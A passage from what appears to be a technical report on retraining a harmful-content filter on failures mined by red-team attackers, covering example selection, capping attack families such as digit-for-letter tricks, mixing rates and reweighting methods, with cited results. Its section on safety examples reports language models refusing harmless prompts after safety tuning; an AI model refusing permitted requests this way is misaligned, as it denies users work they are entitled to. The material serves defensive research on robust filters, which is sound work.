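| Data | Random | Highest loss | RHO-LOSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 87% | 90% | 91% |
| CIFAR-10, 10% of labels switched | 85% | 28% | 91% |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs, 100 categories) | 54% | 42% | 61% |
| CIFAR-100, 10% of labels switched | 50% | 4% | 60% |
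| Clothing-1M (clothing photographs from the web) | 70% | 65% | 72% |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 90% | 87% | 92% |
| CoLA (grammatical or not) | 76% | 78% | 80% |

These are final accuracies. On CIFAR-10 with its original labels, choosing the examples with the highest loss worked better than choosing at random, but with a tenth of the labels switched it did much worse. It also did worse than random selection on CIFAR-100, Clothing-1M and film reviews, which had no added noise. RHO-LOSS had the highest accuracy in every row, though its lead on the two text tasks was small.

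The comparison counts passes through the data, so it leaves out some of the computation. *No Train No Gain* (2023) lists the extra work: training the second model, running it once over the whole training set, and computing the current model's loss on many examples that the program then discards. On Clothing-1M, Mindermann and colleagues' method still needed 2.7 times less computation than random selection to reach the same accuracy, including the computation for the second model.

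RHO-LOSS needs to be adapted for mined failures. If the held-out data are all ordinary, the second model will probably miss a new attack as badly as the current model does, and the attack will score close to zero, as if its label were wrong. To prevent this, the engineers would have to hold out some of the mined failures and train the second model on those too. An attack would then score high if the second model had learned to recognise it from other attacks that use the same trick.

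The method also favours common kinds of input over rare ones, because it is designed to reduce average loss on the held-out data. When Mindermann and colleagues built a dataset with a few common categories and many rare ones, RHO-LOSS chose rare examples slightly less often than random selection did. The score reflects how many other errors a fix would correct, but not how harmful those errors are, so someone has to judge the harm of a rare but dangerous failure and give it extra weight.

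### One trick submitted 500 times

Adding one text to the pool 500 times has the same effect as giving it a weight of 500. Attacks that use the same trick in different words are not exact copies, but they change the model in much the same way. A trick can therefore get a large weight without anyone choosing it, simply because the trick was easy and the attackers were paid for each success. At Redwood Research, many contractors found a simple tactic and used it over and over.

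Suppose a pool of 1,600 failures has 500 that replace letters with digits and 20 examples of each of 55 other tricks. The digit trick makes up 31% of the pool and each of the others 1.25%. Until the model learns to handle the digit trick, the quickest way to reduce the loss may be to flag any text with digits in its words, including harmless text. If the 500 all came from one person who misunderstood the instructions, the pool could also contain 500 labels that are wrong in the same way.

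A remedy is to group the failures into attack families, each with its own method or trick, and cap how much any family can count. With a cap of 20, the digit trick would have the same influence as each of the others, about 1.8% of the capped pool. Keeping only 20 of its examples would waste the rest, and a varied set of wordings makes it harder for the model to memorise any one of them. It is better to draw a new 20 for each pass through the data, or to keep all 500 and give each a sample weight of

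min(1, cap / family size),

which here is 20/500, or 0.04.

The cap can differ between families, depending on how often real users are likely to try the trick and how much harm it would do. The number of times hired attackers submitted a trick is a poor guide to either. A family of death threats, for example, could have a cap several times higher than a family of mild insults.

The easiest time to sort failures into families is when the attack comes in, by asking the attacker to name the trick. Machine-made paraphrases should go into the family of the original attack, since each would otherwise count as a new discovery. Automatic grouping by similarity takes less work, but it may group texts that share a topic rather than a trick. If the families are too narrow, one trick can be split across ten families and get ten times its cap. If they are too broad, a rare and dangerous variant has to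 share a cap with hundreds of routine ones and may hardly appear in training.

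## What share of the training data should be failures

Once the failures have correct labels and no single trick dominates the pool, the filter's makers have to decide how much of each pass through the data the pool should fill. If each of F failures counts w times and each of N ordinary examples counts once, the failures contribute wF to a total of wF + N. The mixing rate is therefore

m = wF / (wF + N).

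Solving for the weight that produces a chosen share gives

w = mN / ((1 − m)F).

For the filter with 1,600 failures and 160,000 ordinary examples, this works out as follows.

| Mixing rate | Times each failure appears per pass | Examples per pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 161,600 |
| 5% | 5.3 | 168,400 |
| 10% | 11 | 177,800 |
| 20% | 25 | 200,000 |
| 50% | 100 | 320,000 |
| 80% | 400 | 800,000 |

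At a share of 20%, each failure appears 25 times per pass, or 100 times in four passes. Repeating failures only a few times hardly changes their share. The three- to fivefold repetition that made almost no difference for Ziegler and colleagues would have raised the share of failures in their first round from 0.9% to only 3% or 4%.

The weight also has to fall as the pool of failures grows. If w stays at 25 while the pool grows from 1,600 failures to 6,400, their share rises from 20% to 50%. Keeping the share at 20% would mean lowering w to 6.25.

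### Adding failures or replacing ordinary data

The makers can add the failures to the ordinary data or replace ordinary examples with them. To reach a 20% share by replacement, they would drop 32,000 ordinary texts from the 160,000 training examples and show each failure 20 times to fill those places.

An experiment that adds failures to the ordinary data tests whether the new model is better than the old one, which is usually what the makers want to know, but it doesn't show why. At a weight of 25, the failures make each pass through the data a quarter longer, so the new model also gets more training, and 40,000 extra ordinary texts might have helped as much. Replacing ordinary texts with failures keeps the amount of training equal, so a gain must come from the kind of example. But if accuracy on ordinary texts falls, the cause could be either the added failures or the removal of ordinary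 texts.

Nie, Williams and colleagues ran both kinds of experiment in *Adversarial NLI* (2019). They collected the three rounds of human-written statements that Sinha and colleagues later used as attacks. Their ordinary data was the 943,000 examples in two standard collections, SNLI and MNLI. In one comparison, they replaced 17% of these with the 162,865 training examples they had collected, and trained a RoBERTa classifier on each version of the data.

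| Training data (same total size) | Round 1 attacks | Round 2 attacks | Round 3 attacks | SNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary only | 48.0% | 24.8% | 31.1% | 93.2% | 90.8% |
| 17% replaced | 73.3% | 42.4% | 40.5% | 93.3% | 90.8% |

Accuracy on the attacks rose by 9 to 25 points, and accuracy on ordinary data stayed the same. The ordinary datasets were probably large enough to lose a sixth of their examples without reducing accuracy, but a smaller project's datasets might not be.

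When the team added the new data instead, RoBERTa again lost nothing on ordinary examples, while BERT, an older classifier, lost about one point on MNLI. RoBERTa trained on the new data alone scored 83.5% on SNLI, compared with 92.6% for the full mixture, and did 1 to 6 points worse on each of the three rounds of attacks. The ordinary data therefore helped even against attackers, although the full mixture was several times larger.

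Most of the project's training examples were not mined failures, however, because the team also kept statements that the classifier had judged correctly. Writers fooled the classifier, with other people confirming the label, in only 9.5% of cases, and 6,400 of those cases went into the development and test sets. That leaves roughly 9,700 confirmed failures for training, about 6% of the new examples and 1% of the mixture in the table. Nie and colleagues found confirmed failures much more useful than the same number of unverified examples, so a pool of failures alone might need far fewer than 162,865 entries to achieve the same gain.

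The comparison can also depend on the goal. *Adversarial NLI* tested classifiers on the task they had trained for, while *New Protocols and Negative Results for Textual Entailment Data Collection* (2020) used the same data to prepare models for other language tasks. The full set of attack data prepared models slightly better than MNLI did, but MNLI was consistently better with 8,500 examples of each, so some of the attack data's apparent advantage had come from its size.

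### How Adversarial NLI weighted its rounds

In *Adversarial NLI*, its public release of the data and code, Facebook Research describes it as an important detail that it combined three ordinary datasets and repeated the examples from the attack rounds. A later classifier based mostly on that code, *deberta-v3-large-snli_mnli_fever_anli_R1_R2_R3-nli*, was trained with a weight of 1 for each ordinary dataset and weights of 10, 20 and 10 for the three attack rounds.

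If those weights are repeat counts, the attack rounds supply about 2.1 million examples per pass, and SNLI and MNLI supply 943,000. The attack rounds' share of the training data rises from 15% to 69%, or slightly less with the third ordinary collection included. Confirmed failures, by the same estimate as before, make up only about 4%. A project that filled 69% of its training data with confirmed failures would therefore train on a very different mixture.

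The classifier reached 77.5%, 63.6% and 61.2% on the three rounds of test attacks, compared with RoBERTa's 73.8%, 48.9% and 44.4%. It also uses a newer language model, so the weights may have contributed little to the improvement. The model's description gives no reason why the second round counts double.

### How the share changes the scores

A filter's score depends on how common harmful texts were in its training data, as well as on the text itself. The effect is easiest to see in log-odds, the natural logarithm of a probability divided by its complement. Log-odds are 0 at a probability of 50%, 2.2 at 90% and −2.2 at 10%. If a fraction q of the training examples is harmful, Bayes' rule gives

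log-odds of harm = log( P(text | harmful) / P(text | harmless) ) + log( q / (1 − q) ).

The first term compares how often such a text occurs among harmful texts and among harmless ones. Only the second depends on the proportions. If the filter will work where a fraction p of texts is harmful, its makers can correct the score by adding

log( p / (1 − p) ) − log( q / (1 − q) )

to the log-odds. With q = 50% and p = 2%, the shift is about −3.9. A score of 90% then becomes 16%, and a text needs an uncorrected score of 98% before it is as likely to be harmful as not.

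In *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification*, Grosse, Papernot and colleagues (2016) trained networks to recognise malicious Android apps, using a collection of 123,453 harmless and 5,560 malicious apps. They varied the share of malware in each training batch without adding any failures. These are the results for a network with two layers of 200 units.

| Malware in training batches | Malicious apps missed | Harmless apps flagged |
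|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17.2% | 0.3% |
| 20% | 8.7% | 1.3% |
| 30% | 9.7% | 1.3% |
| 40% | 8.1% | 3.2% |
| 50% | 6.4% | 4.0% |

Raising the share of malware in the training data from 10% to 50% caught about 600 more malicious apps and flagged about 4,500 more harmless ones. The change in proportions adds 2.2 to the log-odds, so in theory lowering the first network's threshold from 50% to 10% would give much the same result without retraining. Grosse and colleagues didn't test this, so the experiment doesn't show whether training on more malware taught the network anything new.

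### Why the correction fails for mined failures

The correction assumes that the harmful texts in training resemble the harmful texts the filter will process in use, and likewise for harmless texts. Mined failures violate this assumption because searchers chose them from texts that the model misses.

Suppose 16,000 of the 160,000 ordinary texts are harmful, and the developers add the 1,600 failures, all harmful, with a weight of 25 each. The harmful share of the training data rises from 10% to 28%. If 10% of the texts the filter receives in use will still be harmful, the log-odds correction is −1.25. As in the pool described earlier, 500 of the failures replace letters with digits. Among the ordinary texts, 160 harmful and 720 harmless ones also have digits in their words.

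| Kind of text | Harmful in ordinary data | Harmful in the training mixture | After the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits in words | 18% | 95% | 83% |
| Plain wording | 10% | 10% | 3% |

The failures add 12,500 copies to the harmful texts with digits and none to the harmful texts in plain wording. The correction lowers every text's score by the same amount, which is far too little for the texts with digits and makes the scores of the plain ones too low, since they needed no correction. If many attackers adopt the digit trick, 18% will also become too low, but we can't tell from the pool how many will.

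The makers should therefore choose the threshold again after retraining, on ordinary texts that the classifier hasn't trained on. If they can accept blocking 1% of harmless posts, they could label 10,000 recent posts and set the threshold so that 1% of the harmless ones score above it. If 2% of posts are harmful, the sample would contain only about 200 harmful ones, enough for a rough estimate of how many the filter misses.

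A new threshold can restore the old false positive rate, but it can't change the order of the scores. In the example, a harmless post with digits in its words may still score higher than a plain insult, so any threshold low enough to catch the insult also blocks the harmless post. Correcting the order takes different training data, such as more harmless posts with digits in their words.

### Retraining a malware detector on its failures

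Grosse and colleagues also tested the effect of increasing the number of failures. They disguised malicious apps by adding up to 20 entries to the manifest, a file that lists an app's components and permissions, but left the code unchanged so the apps still worked. They then continued training their networks on 20, 100 or 250 disguised apps, attacked the retrained networks again, and measured how much previously detected malware now escaped detection.

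For a network trained with 30% malware, the escape rate fell from 73% to 67% after retraining on 100 disguised apps. After retraining on 250 apps it rose again, reaching as much as 79% for the networks trained with 30% and 40% malware. The network trained with 50% malware improved only when retrained on 250 apps, from 69% to 68%.

This experiment changed the number of failures but not their share. The team mixed the disguised apps with harmless ones at each network's usual ratio, so the first network's retraining batch was 30% disguised apps whether it contained 100 or 250 of them. The batch apparently had no undisguised malware, and a larger batch may have pulled the network further from what it had learnt, though the team didn't test this explanation.

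The baseline is also uncertain. The paper gives an escape rate of 73% before retraining, but elsewhere it gives 63% for a network with the same design and malware ratio. If two training runs can differ by that much, the six-point fall after retraining could be due to chance. Measured against the 63% baseline, retraining would have increased the escape rate.

*Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why more failures might do harm. It proves that, for a simple linear classifier in standard adversarial training, adding hard examples raises accuracy on other hard examples but lowers accuracy on altered versions of them. The proof doesn't cover the networks in the malware experiment, so it is only weak evidence for the pattern.

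### Safety examples and needless refusals

Developers face the same choice when they train a language model to refuse harmful requests. A harmful answer corresponds to a false negative, and a needless refusal to a false positive. The safety examples in these experiments are not always failures of the model being trained, so the shares don't transfer directly to a pool of mined failures.

*Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) added between 100 and 2,000 safety examples to 20,000 ordinary instructions, so the safety examples made up 0.5% to 9% of the training data. They started as questions that people had written to draw harmful answers from other models. Another language model turned the questions into instructions and wrote safe replies, mostly refusals. Without the safety examples, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model gave unsafe answers to 44 of 50 malicious instructions,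 so it would probably have failed on many of the training examples too.

Adding as few as 100 safety examples to the training data made the model's answers less harmful, and adding 500 to 1,000, or about 2% to 5% of the data, brought a substantial improvement. With 2,000, the model replied too cautiously to more than half of 50 harmless prompts, such as "Where can I shoot a photo?", that resembled harmful ones. Fifty prompts allow only a rough estimate, but over-caution increased with the number of safety examples.

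Ordinary tests did not detect this. Accuracy on three standard question sets changed by less than one point at every amount of safety data, because few of those questions look dangerous. Developers of an abuse filter could similarly miss false positives if they tested it only on harmless texts that no one would confuse with abuse.

Bianchi and colleagues suspected that the training data had too few harmless requests that look harmful. They also found that models trained on safety examples phrased as questions, such as "How do I break into a house?", obeyed harmful instructions more often than models trained on examples phrased as instructions. Adding more examples in the wrong form may therefore raise the share of failures in the training data without fixing the failures that matter.

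### No share suits every task

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 have not produced a mixing rate that other projects could copy. The best rate depends on the quality of the safety data, the rest of the mixture, and whether the test counts needless refusals.

*Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs* (2025) tried mixtures with 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% general data. Every mixture that included general data left the model easier to attack than the one without it, and the paper advises dataset makers to leave such data out. But the experiment measured only attack success, the share of attacks that draw a harmful answer, so a model that refused every request would score perfectly.

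*Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) measured both kinds of error after training on harmful prompts alone. In an 8-billion-parameter model, attack success on one test fell from 11.5% to between 2% and 3%. Refusals of harmless prompts written like attacks rose from 20–22% to 74–84%, and refusals of plainly harmless prompts rose from 4.5% to 32–36%. A 3-billion-parameter model became even harder to attack, but it refused 90–94% of the harmless prompts written like attacks. A share of 100% is therefore a poor choice for most uses, even though it reduces attack success the most.

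More safety data doesn't always improve safety either. *DataRx* (2026) mixed different amounts of it into training on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Attack success rose as the share of safety examples from the BeaverTails dataset grew. A small amount of data from another dataset, Aegis, cut attack success sharply, but larger amounts sometimes raised it again. *DataRx* suggests that the cause was noisy examples in BeaverTails and narrow coverage in Aegis. Choosing the share by testing only one of these datasets would have given the wrong share for the other.

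*Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026) searched a grid of 1,000 to 1,400 safety examples and 600 to 1,400 examples meant to prevent needless refusals, and found the best balance at 1,200 of each. Equal numbers may suit that model, but the grid was narrow. The examples meant to prevent refusals were also specially chosen harmless prompts, so a filter's makers couldn't expect the same balance from equal numbers of failures and ordinary posts.

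The content of the examples can matter as much as their number. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) varied how closely the harmless training prompts resembled the wording that had come to trigger refusals. Less similar prompts tended to reduce attack success but increase refusals. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) tested safety sets of 256 to 2,048 examples. At every size, models trained only on the reasons for refusing gave fewer needless refusals than models whose training answers included a refusal statement.

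Some projects copy their share from earlier work. *FalseReject* (2025) used 90% general data and 10% safety data because an earlier project had done so. Using the same split makes the two projects' results easier to compare, but it is not evidence that 10% is the best share for either.

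## How much each failure should count

The mixing rate sets the total weight of the pool of mined failures. Engineers can divide that weight evenly or use a rule that gives some failures more than others. The best-known rules depend only on how badly the current model does on each example.

### AdaBoost and focal loss

AdaBoost, which Freund and Schapire introduced in 1995, trains a series of simple classifiers and combines their votes. After training each one, it raises the weight of the examples that the classifier got wrong. If those examples hold a share ε of the total weight, each of them gains a factor of

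(1 − ε) / ε

over the others. At an error rate of 10%, the factor is 0.9/0.1 = 9. The misclassified examples then hold exactly half the total weight, since 0.1 × 9 = 0.9. The same thing happens at any error rate, so a new classifier that merely repeated the last one's answers would be right only half the time.

If the filter with 1,600 failures and 160,000 ordinary examples got all the ordinary examples right, AdaBoost's rule would give each failure a weight of 100, which is a mixing rate of 50%. But AdaBoost keeps its earlier classifiers in the vote, so a later one can specialise in hard cases. A retrained filter usually replaces the old one and has to handle ordinary text by itself, so the case for 50% is much weaker.

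Focal loss adjusts the weights continuously during training. It multiplies the cross-entropy loss by a factor that shrinks as the model improves on an example:

focal loss = −(1 − p)^γ · ln p.

With γ = 2, focal loss multiplies an example's loss by 0.9² = 0.81 when the correct label gets a probability of 0.1. At a probability of 0.9, the factor is 0.01, or 81 times smaller. If every text had exactly the average loss assumed earlier for its group (3.0 for failures and 0.05 for ordinary texts), focal loss would raise the failures' share of the total loss from just over a third to more than 99%.

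Both rules also raise the weight of mislabelled examples. With AdaBoost, the increases compound. If every classifier in the series had an error rate of 10%, the weight of an example they all got wrong would grow by a factor of 9 per classifier relative to one they all got right, or by 6,561 after four classifiers. A correctly labelled hard example loses weight again once a classifier learns it, but a mislabelled one may keep gaining.

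Long and Servedio proved in 2008 that giving extra weight to mislabelled examples can ruin boosting methods that minimise a convex function of the margin (how far an example lies on the correct side of the boundary), such as AdaBoost. For any nonzero rate of random label noise, they could construct a simple dataset that such a method learns well from clean labels, but on which the noise reduces its accuracy to chance. Because they designed these datasets for the proof, the result doesn't show how often this happens with real data. It is still a good reason to cap the weights and check the labels of the examples that gain the most weight.

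### Costs and importance weights

Engineers can also set weights from what they know about the filter's use. A cost weight is proportional to the harm that an error would do. An importance weight corrects for examples that are rarer or more common in training than in use:

importance weight = (share of such texts in use) / (share of such texts in training).

If texts with digits in place of letters make up 0.5% of the training data and 2% of the posts the filter will receive, their importance weight is 4. If missing one also does five times the usual harm, the combined weight is 20. This weighting applies the formula for a failure's value, harm × frequency, to training, and the frequency is as hard to guess here as it is when valuing a failure.

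When the harm depends only on the type of error, adjusting the classifier's threshold has the same effect as weighting examples by harm, without retraining. If a false negative does 49 times as much harm as a false positive, the filter should block any text with more than a 1/50 chance of being harmful. Weighting is more useful when some harmful texts are much worse than others, because it can influence which ones the model learns to catch.

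### Upweighting a first model's errors

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, reweighted errors only once. They trained a first model briefly, listed the training examples it got wrong, and trained a second model to minimise

λ · (total loss on the listed examples) + (total loss on the rest).

In practice, each listed example was repeated λ times. Training of the first model had to stop early, because otherwise the model might fit the whole training set and leave no errors to list. These errors came from ordinary data rather than a deliberate search, but the weighting problem is the same.

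They aimed to help groups of examples on which ordinary training does badly. In Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs pasted onto new backgrounds, 95% of the waterbirds appear over water, so a model can do well by relying on the background but fail on waterbirds over land. In CelebA, the task is to predict whether a celebrity is blond, and blond men are rare. In MultiNLI (MNLI), words such as "never" usually go with contradictions, and in CivilComments, toxicity is correlated with mentions of groups such as Muslims or women.

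| Dataset | λ | Worst group, ordinary training | Worst group, Just Train Twice | Average, ordinary training | Average, Just Train Twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 100 | 72.6% | 86.7% | 97.3% | 93.3% |
| CelebA | 50 | 47.2% | 81.1% | 95.6% | 88.0% |
| MultiNLI | 6 | 67.9% | 72.6% | 82.4% | 78.6% |
| CivilComments | 6 | 57.4% | 69.3% | 92.6% | 91.1% |

A rough calculation from Liu and colleagues' figures suggests that the first model misclassified about 260 of the 4,795 Waterbirds examples. A hundred copies of each error would make up about 85% of the training data. On CelebA, the share was about 82%. Shares this high lowered average accuracy by 4 to 8 points, which might be too much for a filter that mostly processes harmless posts. The weights for the two text tasks were far smaller, but Liu and colleagues tried none above 6 on those tasks.

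The exact examples hardly mattered. Replacing each listed Waterbirds photograph with a random one of the same type of bird on the same type of background lowered worst-group accuracy by only 0.7 points, while removing all the waterbirds on water backgrounds from the list lowered it by 6 points. If mined failures behave the same way, engineers should weight them by attack family and not worry much about the loss on each text.

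Updating the list too often lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. Accuracy was 77.1% with a new list every 10 epochs and 72.1% with one every 20, compared with 86.8% for every 30 and 88.6% for every 50. Liu and colleagues don't know why. Examples may drop off the list as soon as the model learns them, lose their extra weight, and then become errors again. The researchers saw similar swings in a method that always gives extra weight to the examples with the highest current loss. At some points in training, those examples included as little as 20% of the worst group.

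The method also depends on tuning. The team chose λ and the other settings by accuracy on the worst group in a validation set. When the team used average accuracy instead, Just Train Twice scored 62.5% on the worst Waterbirds group, 10 points below ordinary training. A validation set of about 120 photographs with group labels was enough to avoid this, but with half as many, worst-group accuracy fell to 76.0%.

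### Giving the worst group the most weight

If every training example has a group label, engineers can train for the worst group directly. This is group DRO, short for group distributionally robust optimisation, which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) tested in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. Its objective is

min over θ of max over g of (average loss on group g).

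For a filter, the groups could be the attack families and one or more kinds of ordinary text. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, give the rule for updating the weights:

new weight of g ∝ old weight of g × exp(ν · loss on g).

The algorithm then rescales the weights to add up to 1. Suppose two families start with equal weights and have average losses of 2.0 and 0.1. With ν = 0.01, the harder family would hold 87% of the weight after 100 steps if the losses stayed the same. Normally its loss would fall as the model learned, so its weight would grow more slowly. A family full of wrong labels might keep a high loss and dominate training, much as mislabelled examples do in boosting.

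In Liu and colleagues' comparison, group DRO had higher worst-group accuracy than Just Train Twice on all four datasets: 91.4% on Waterbirds, 88.9% on CelebA, 77.7% on MultiNLI and 69.9% on CivilComments. Group labels are therefore valuable, and for mined failures they are easy to get if the attackers say which trick they used. But on CivilComments, balancing toxic and harmless comments worked about as well as group DRO.

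Small groups need extra weight because a model can fit their few examples without learning what they have in common. In one of Sagawa and colleagues' Waterbirds models, accuracy was 15.4 points lower on test data than on training data for the smallest group, but only 1.0 point lower for the largest. They proposed adding C/√n to each group's loss before picking the group with the highest loss, where n is the group's size and C is a constant. With C = 1, this would add 0.22 to the loss for a family of 20 attacks and 0.04 for a family of 500.

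*Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting* (2023) describes retraining only the last layer of an ordinary classifier, using held-out data with equal numbers of examples from each group. This gives results similar to group DRO with less computation, and it needs group labels only for the held-out data.

### Repeating an example or multiplying its loss

Repeating a failure 100 times has the same average effect on training as multiplying its loss by 100, apart from an overall scale factor that engineers can offset by adjusting the step size. The individual training steps are very different, though, for example when 1,600 failures and 160,000 ordinary examples arrive in random batches of 32.

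| | 100 copies of each failure | Loss multiplied by 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of failures in a batch | 16 | 0.3 |
| Batches without any failure | almost none | 73% |
| Typical variation in the failures' total weight | 18% of its average | 177% of its average |

Copying the failures makes them about half of every batch. If their loss is weighted instead, most batches contain no failures, but when one does appear, it can outweigh the other 31 examples by more than three to one. This unevenness adds noise to the gradient, the direction in which training moves the model's parameters, and may force the engineers to use smaller steps. Copying avoids this problem but makes each pass through the data longer. The difference is minor for small weights such as 2 or 3. Some training programs also divide each batch's loss by the batch's total weight, which makes the two methods differ even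 on average.

### Why weights can fade in large networks

Byrd and Lipton found in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2018) that weighting some training examples more heavily may have no lasting effect on a large network. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 photographs of each, and weighted one class up to 256 times as much as the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network classified as dogs. After 1,000 epochs, most weights gave results indistinguishable from those of unweighted training. Networks trained with different weights agreed on most individual images, about as often as networks that differed only in their random starting point.

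The effect of the weights faded because the networks could fit every training example. A small model can't fit them all, so the weights influence which ones it gets wrong, but a network that fits every example has no errors to shift from one to another. Byrd and Lipton also switched 5% of the labels, and the effect still faded because the networks fitted the wrong labels too.

When Byrd and Lipton trained BERT to recognise paraphrases, the most extreme weights took over 100 epochs to lose their effect. Engineers usually fine-tune BERT for three or four epochs, so weights on mined failures would probably still matter in a text filter trained for only a few epochs.

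Removing examples had a more lasting effect than weighting them. When Byrd and Lipton removed part of one class, the networks assigned more images to the other class, and weighting the loss to compensate did not restore the balance. They weighted whole classes rather than individual failures, but the result suggests that in a long training run, which failures are in the data matters more than how heavily each one is weighted.

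The formula for the loss shows why weights fade. Let m be the log-odds that the model gives to the correct label. When m is large, the cross-entropy loss is close to e^(−m), and multiplying it by a weight w gives

w · e^(−m) = e^(−(m − ln w)).

A weight of 100 thus has the same effect as subtracting 4.6 from m, which matters a great deal when m is 5. But once a model fits all its training examples, it can keep lowering the loss by making its scores more extreme, so m keeps growing. By the time m reaches 500, 4.6 is less than 1% of it.

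In *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021) explain geometrically why weighting examples doesn't change a linear classifier's final boundary when a straight boundary can separate the two classes. Training gradually moves the boundary towards the position farthest from the nearest examples. Weighting an example is like adding copies of it in the same place, which doesn't change any distances.

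*Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) proves that weights affect how fast the boundary reaches its final position. Its bound on the remaining gap shrinks in proportion to 1/log t, where t is the number of training steps, so halving the bound reached at 1,000 steps would take 1,000,000 steps. Larger weights on examples near the boundary can speed this up, which is a reason to give failures more weight even if the final boundary would be the same. The paper also proves that when a linear model can't separate the data, weights permanently affect its solution for the part it can't fit. This could apply to a simple classifier trained on fixed embeddings.

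Zhai and colleagues extended the theory to weights that change during training, as they do in group DRO. In a small demonstration, they trained a linear model on six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one. Ordinary training, importance weighting and group DRO all ended with the same parameters. They proved similar results for very wide neural networks, but only under assumptions that include small training steps and weights that converge to positive values. Real networks trained for only a few epochs don't meet the conditions for these results.

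### How to keep the effect

The effect lasts if training stops early or regularisation (a penalty or other restriction that keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely) is strong enough. Sagawa and colleagues compared ordinary training with group DRO in three settings. The table gives accuracy on the worst group, with ordinary training first and group DRO second.

| Setting | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
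|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, trained until it fits the data | 60.0% / 76.9% | 41.1% / 41.1% | 65.7% / 66.4% |
| Strong L2 penalty | 21.3% / 84.6% | 37.8% / 86.7% | not given |
| Early stopping | 6.7% / 86.0% | 25.0% / 88.3% | 66.0% / 77.7% |

With standard settings, group DRO helped only on Waterbirds. With a strong L2 penalty or early stopping, its worst-group accuracy was 12 to 79 points higher than ordinary training's with the same settings. Some of these gaps are so large because ordinary training did much worse on the worst group once it could no longer fit every training example. An L2 penalty discourages large parameters, which limits how extreme the scores can become. The penalty didn't help BERT on MultiNLI, the only text task, so early stopping looks like the better choice for a text filter.

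Byrd and Lipton found that an L2 penalty restored some of the effect of weights, but dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, did not. They objected that the effect of a weight then depends on the strength of an unrelated penalty, and that nobody knows how to choose that strength. Zhai and colleagues add that weights make a lasting difference only if the penalty is strong enough to significantly worsen the model's fit to its training data. In practice, engineers have to tune the weights, the penalty and the stopping point together.

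Wang and colleagues instead attributed the problem to the loss function. They replaced the exponential tail of cross-entropy with one that falls more slowly, giving an example with a large m a loss of about w/m^α. Under this loss, a weight of 100 is no longer equivalent to a small shift in m, so it continues to matter however large m becomes.

Wang and colleagues tested the new loss on cats and dogs, with ten times as many cats in training, and on a small part of CelebA. They trained the networks until they fitted every training example. With weighted examples, the new loss was up to 9% more accurate than cross-entropy. Raising the weights to a power (1.5 for cats and dogs, 2 for CelebA) raised its accuracy further but made little difference with cross-entropy. Early stopping improved results with both losses, and cross-entropy then came close to the new loss on CelebA. A filter already trained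 with early stopping might therefore gain little from changing its loss. They didn't test text or mined failures.

### Weights in adversarial training

Standard adversarial training gives every altered example the same weight, but several methods give more weight to examples that are easy to attack. MART (Misclassification Aware Adversarial Training) uses a penalty like the one in TRADES, but multiplies it by 1 − p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the correct label of the original image. This multiplier is nine times as large at p = 0.1 as at p = 0.9.

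In *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm*, Gui, Jiang and colleagues (2024) studied a fast version of adversarial training that uses one-step attacks. When they altered only the images that the model already got wrong, training became unstable and the model resisted attacks poorly. When they altered only the images it got right, training was stable, but the model was less resistant than when they altered all of them. The misclassified images were therefore useful but disruptive, which argues against putting nearly all the weight on them.

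GAIRAT (Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training) counts the number of attack steps, κ, needed to fool the model on an example. Holtz, Weng and Mishne (2022), in *Learning Sample Reweighting for Accuracy and Adversarial Robustness*, give its weight as

½ · (1 + tanh(λ + 5 · (1 − 2κ/K))),

where K and λ are settings. With K = 10 and λ = 0, an example that the model gets wrong without any attack has κ = 0 and a weight of almost 1. One that takes five steps has a weight of 0.5, and one that takes ten has a weight of about 0.00005. A mined failure would always have the highest weight, but that weight has a ceiling, unlike the repeated increases in AdaBoost.

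κ depends on the path taken by one attack, projected gradient descent. If that attack needs many steps to fool the model on an example, the example can look safe even when another attack would fool the model easily. Holtz and colleagues point out that GAIRAT is vulnerable to AutoAttack, a stronger combination of several attacks, so its good results against projected gradient descent overstated its robustness. A text filter's robustness could be overstated in the same way if engineers set the weights from one group of attackers and then tested the filter on the same group.

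Other methods base the weight on the margin m, here the probability of the correct label minus that of the most likely wrong label. One sets the weight to exp(−αm), so it falls steadily as the margin grows. Holtz and colleagues found that this margin can be misleading too, because attacks often push an image into a wrong category other than the most likely one.

Their own method, BiLAW, learns the weights. A small network looks at how far the probability of the correct label lies above or below that of every other label, and sets a weight for the example. Each training step has three parts:

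1. Make a trial update of the classifier with the current weights.
2. Attack the trial classifier on separate validation images, and adjust the weighting network to lower the resulting loss.
3. Update the real classifier with the new weights.

Holtz and colleagues report gains on CIFAR-10 of up to 6% in clean accuracy and 5% in accuracy under attack over TRADES and other reweighting methods. For mined failures, learned weights would depend heavily on the validation data. If the data contained only the digit trick, the weighting network would not be trained to favour any other attack family. Including every known family would be better, but the data still couldn't show which weights would help against undiscovered tricks.

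### A second classifier for the failures

*Randomization matters* (Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2020) takes boosting further and leaves the first classifier unchanged. Its method, boosted adversarial training, trains one classifier with standard adversarial training, then a second only on attacks against the first, both successful and unsuccessful. For each input, the system picks one of the two at random. In the main experiments, it picked the first classifier 80% of the time.

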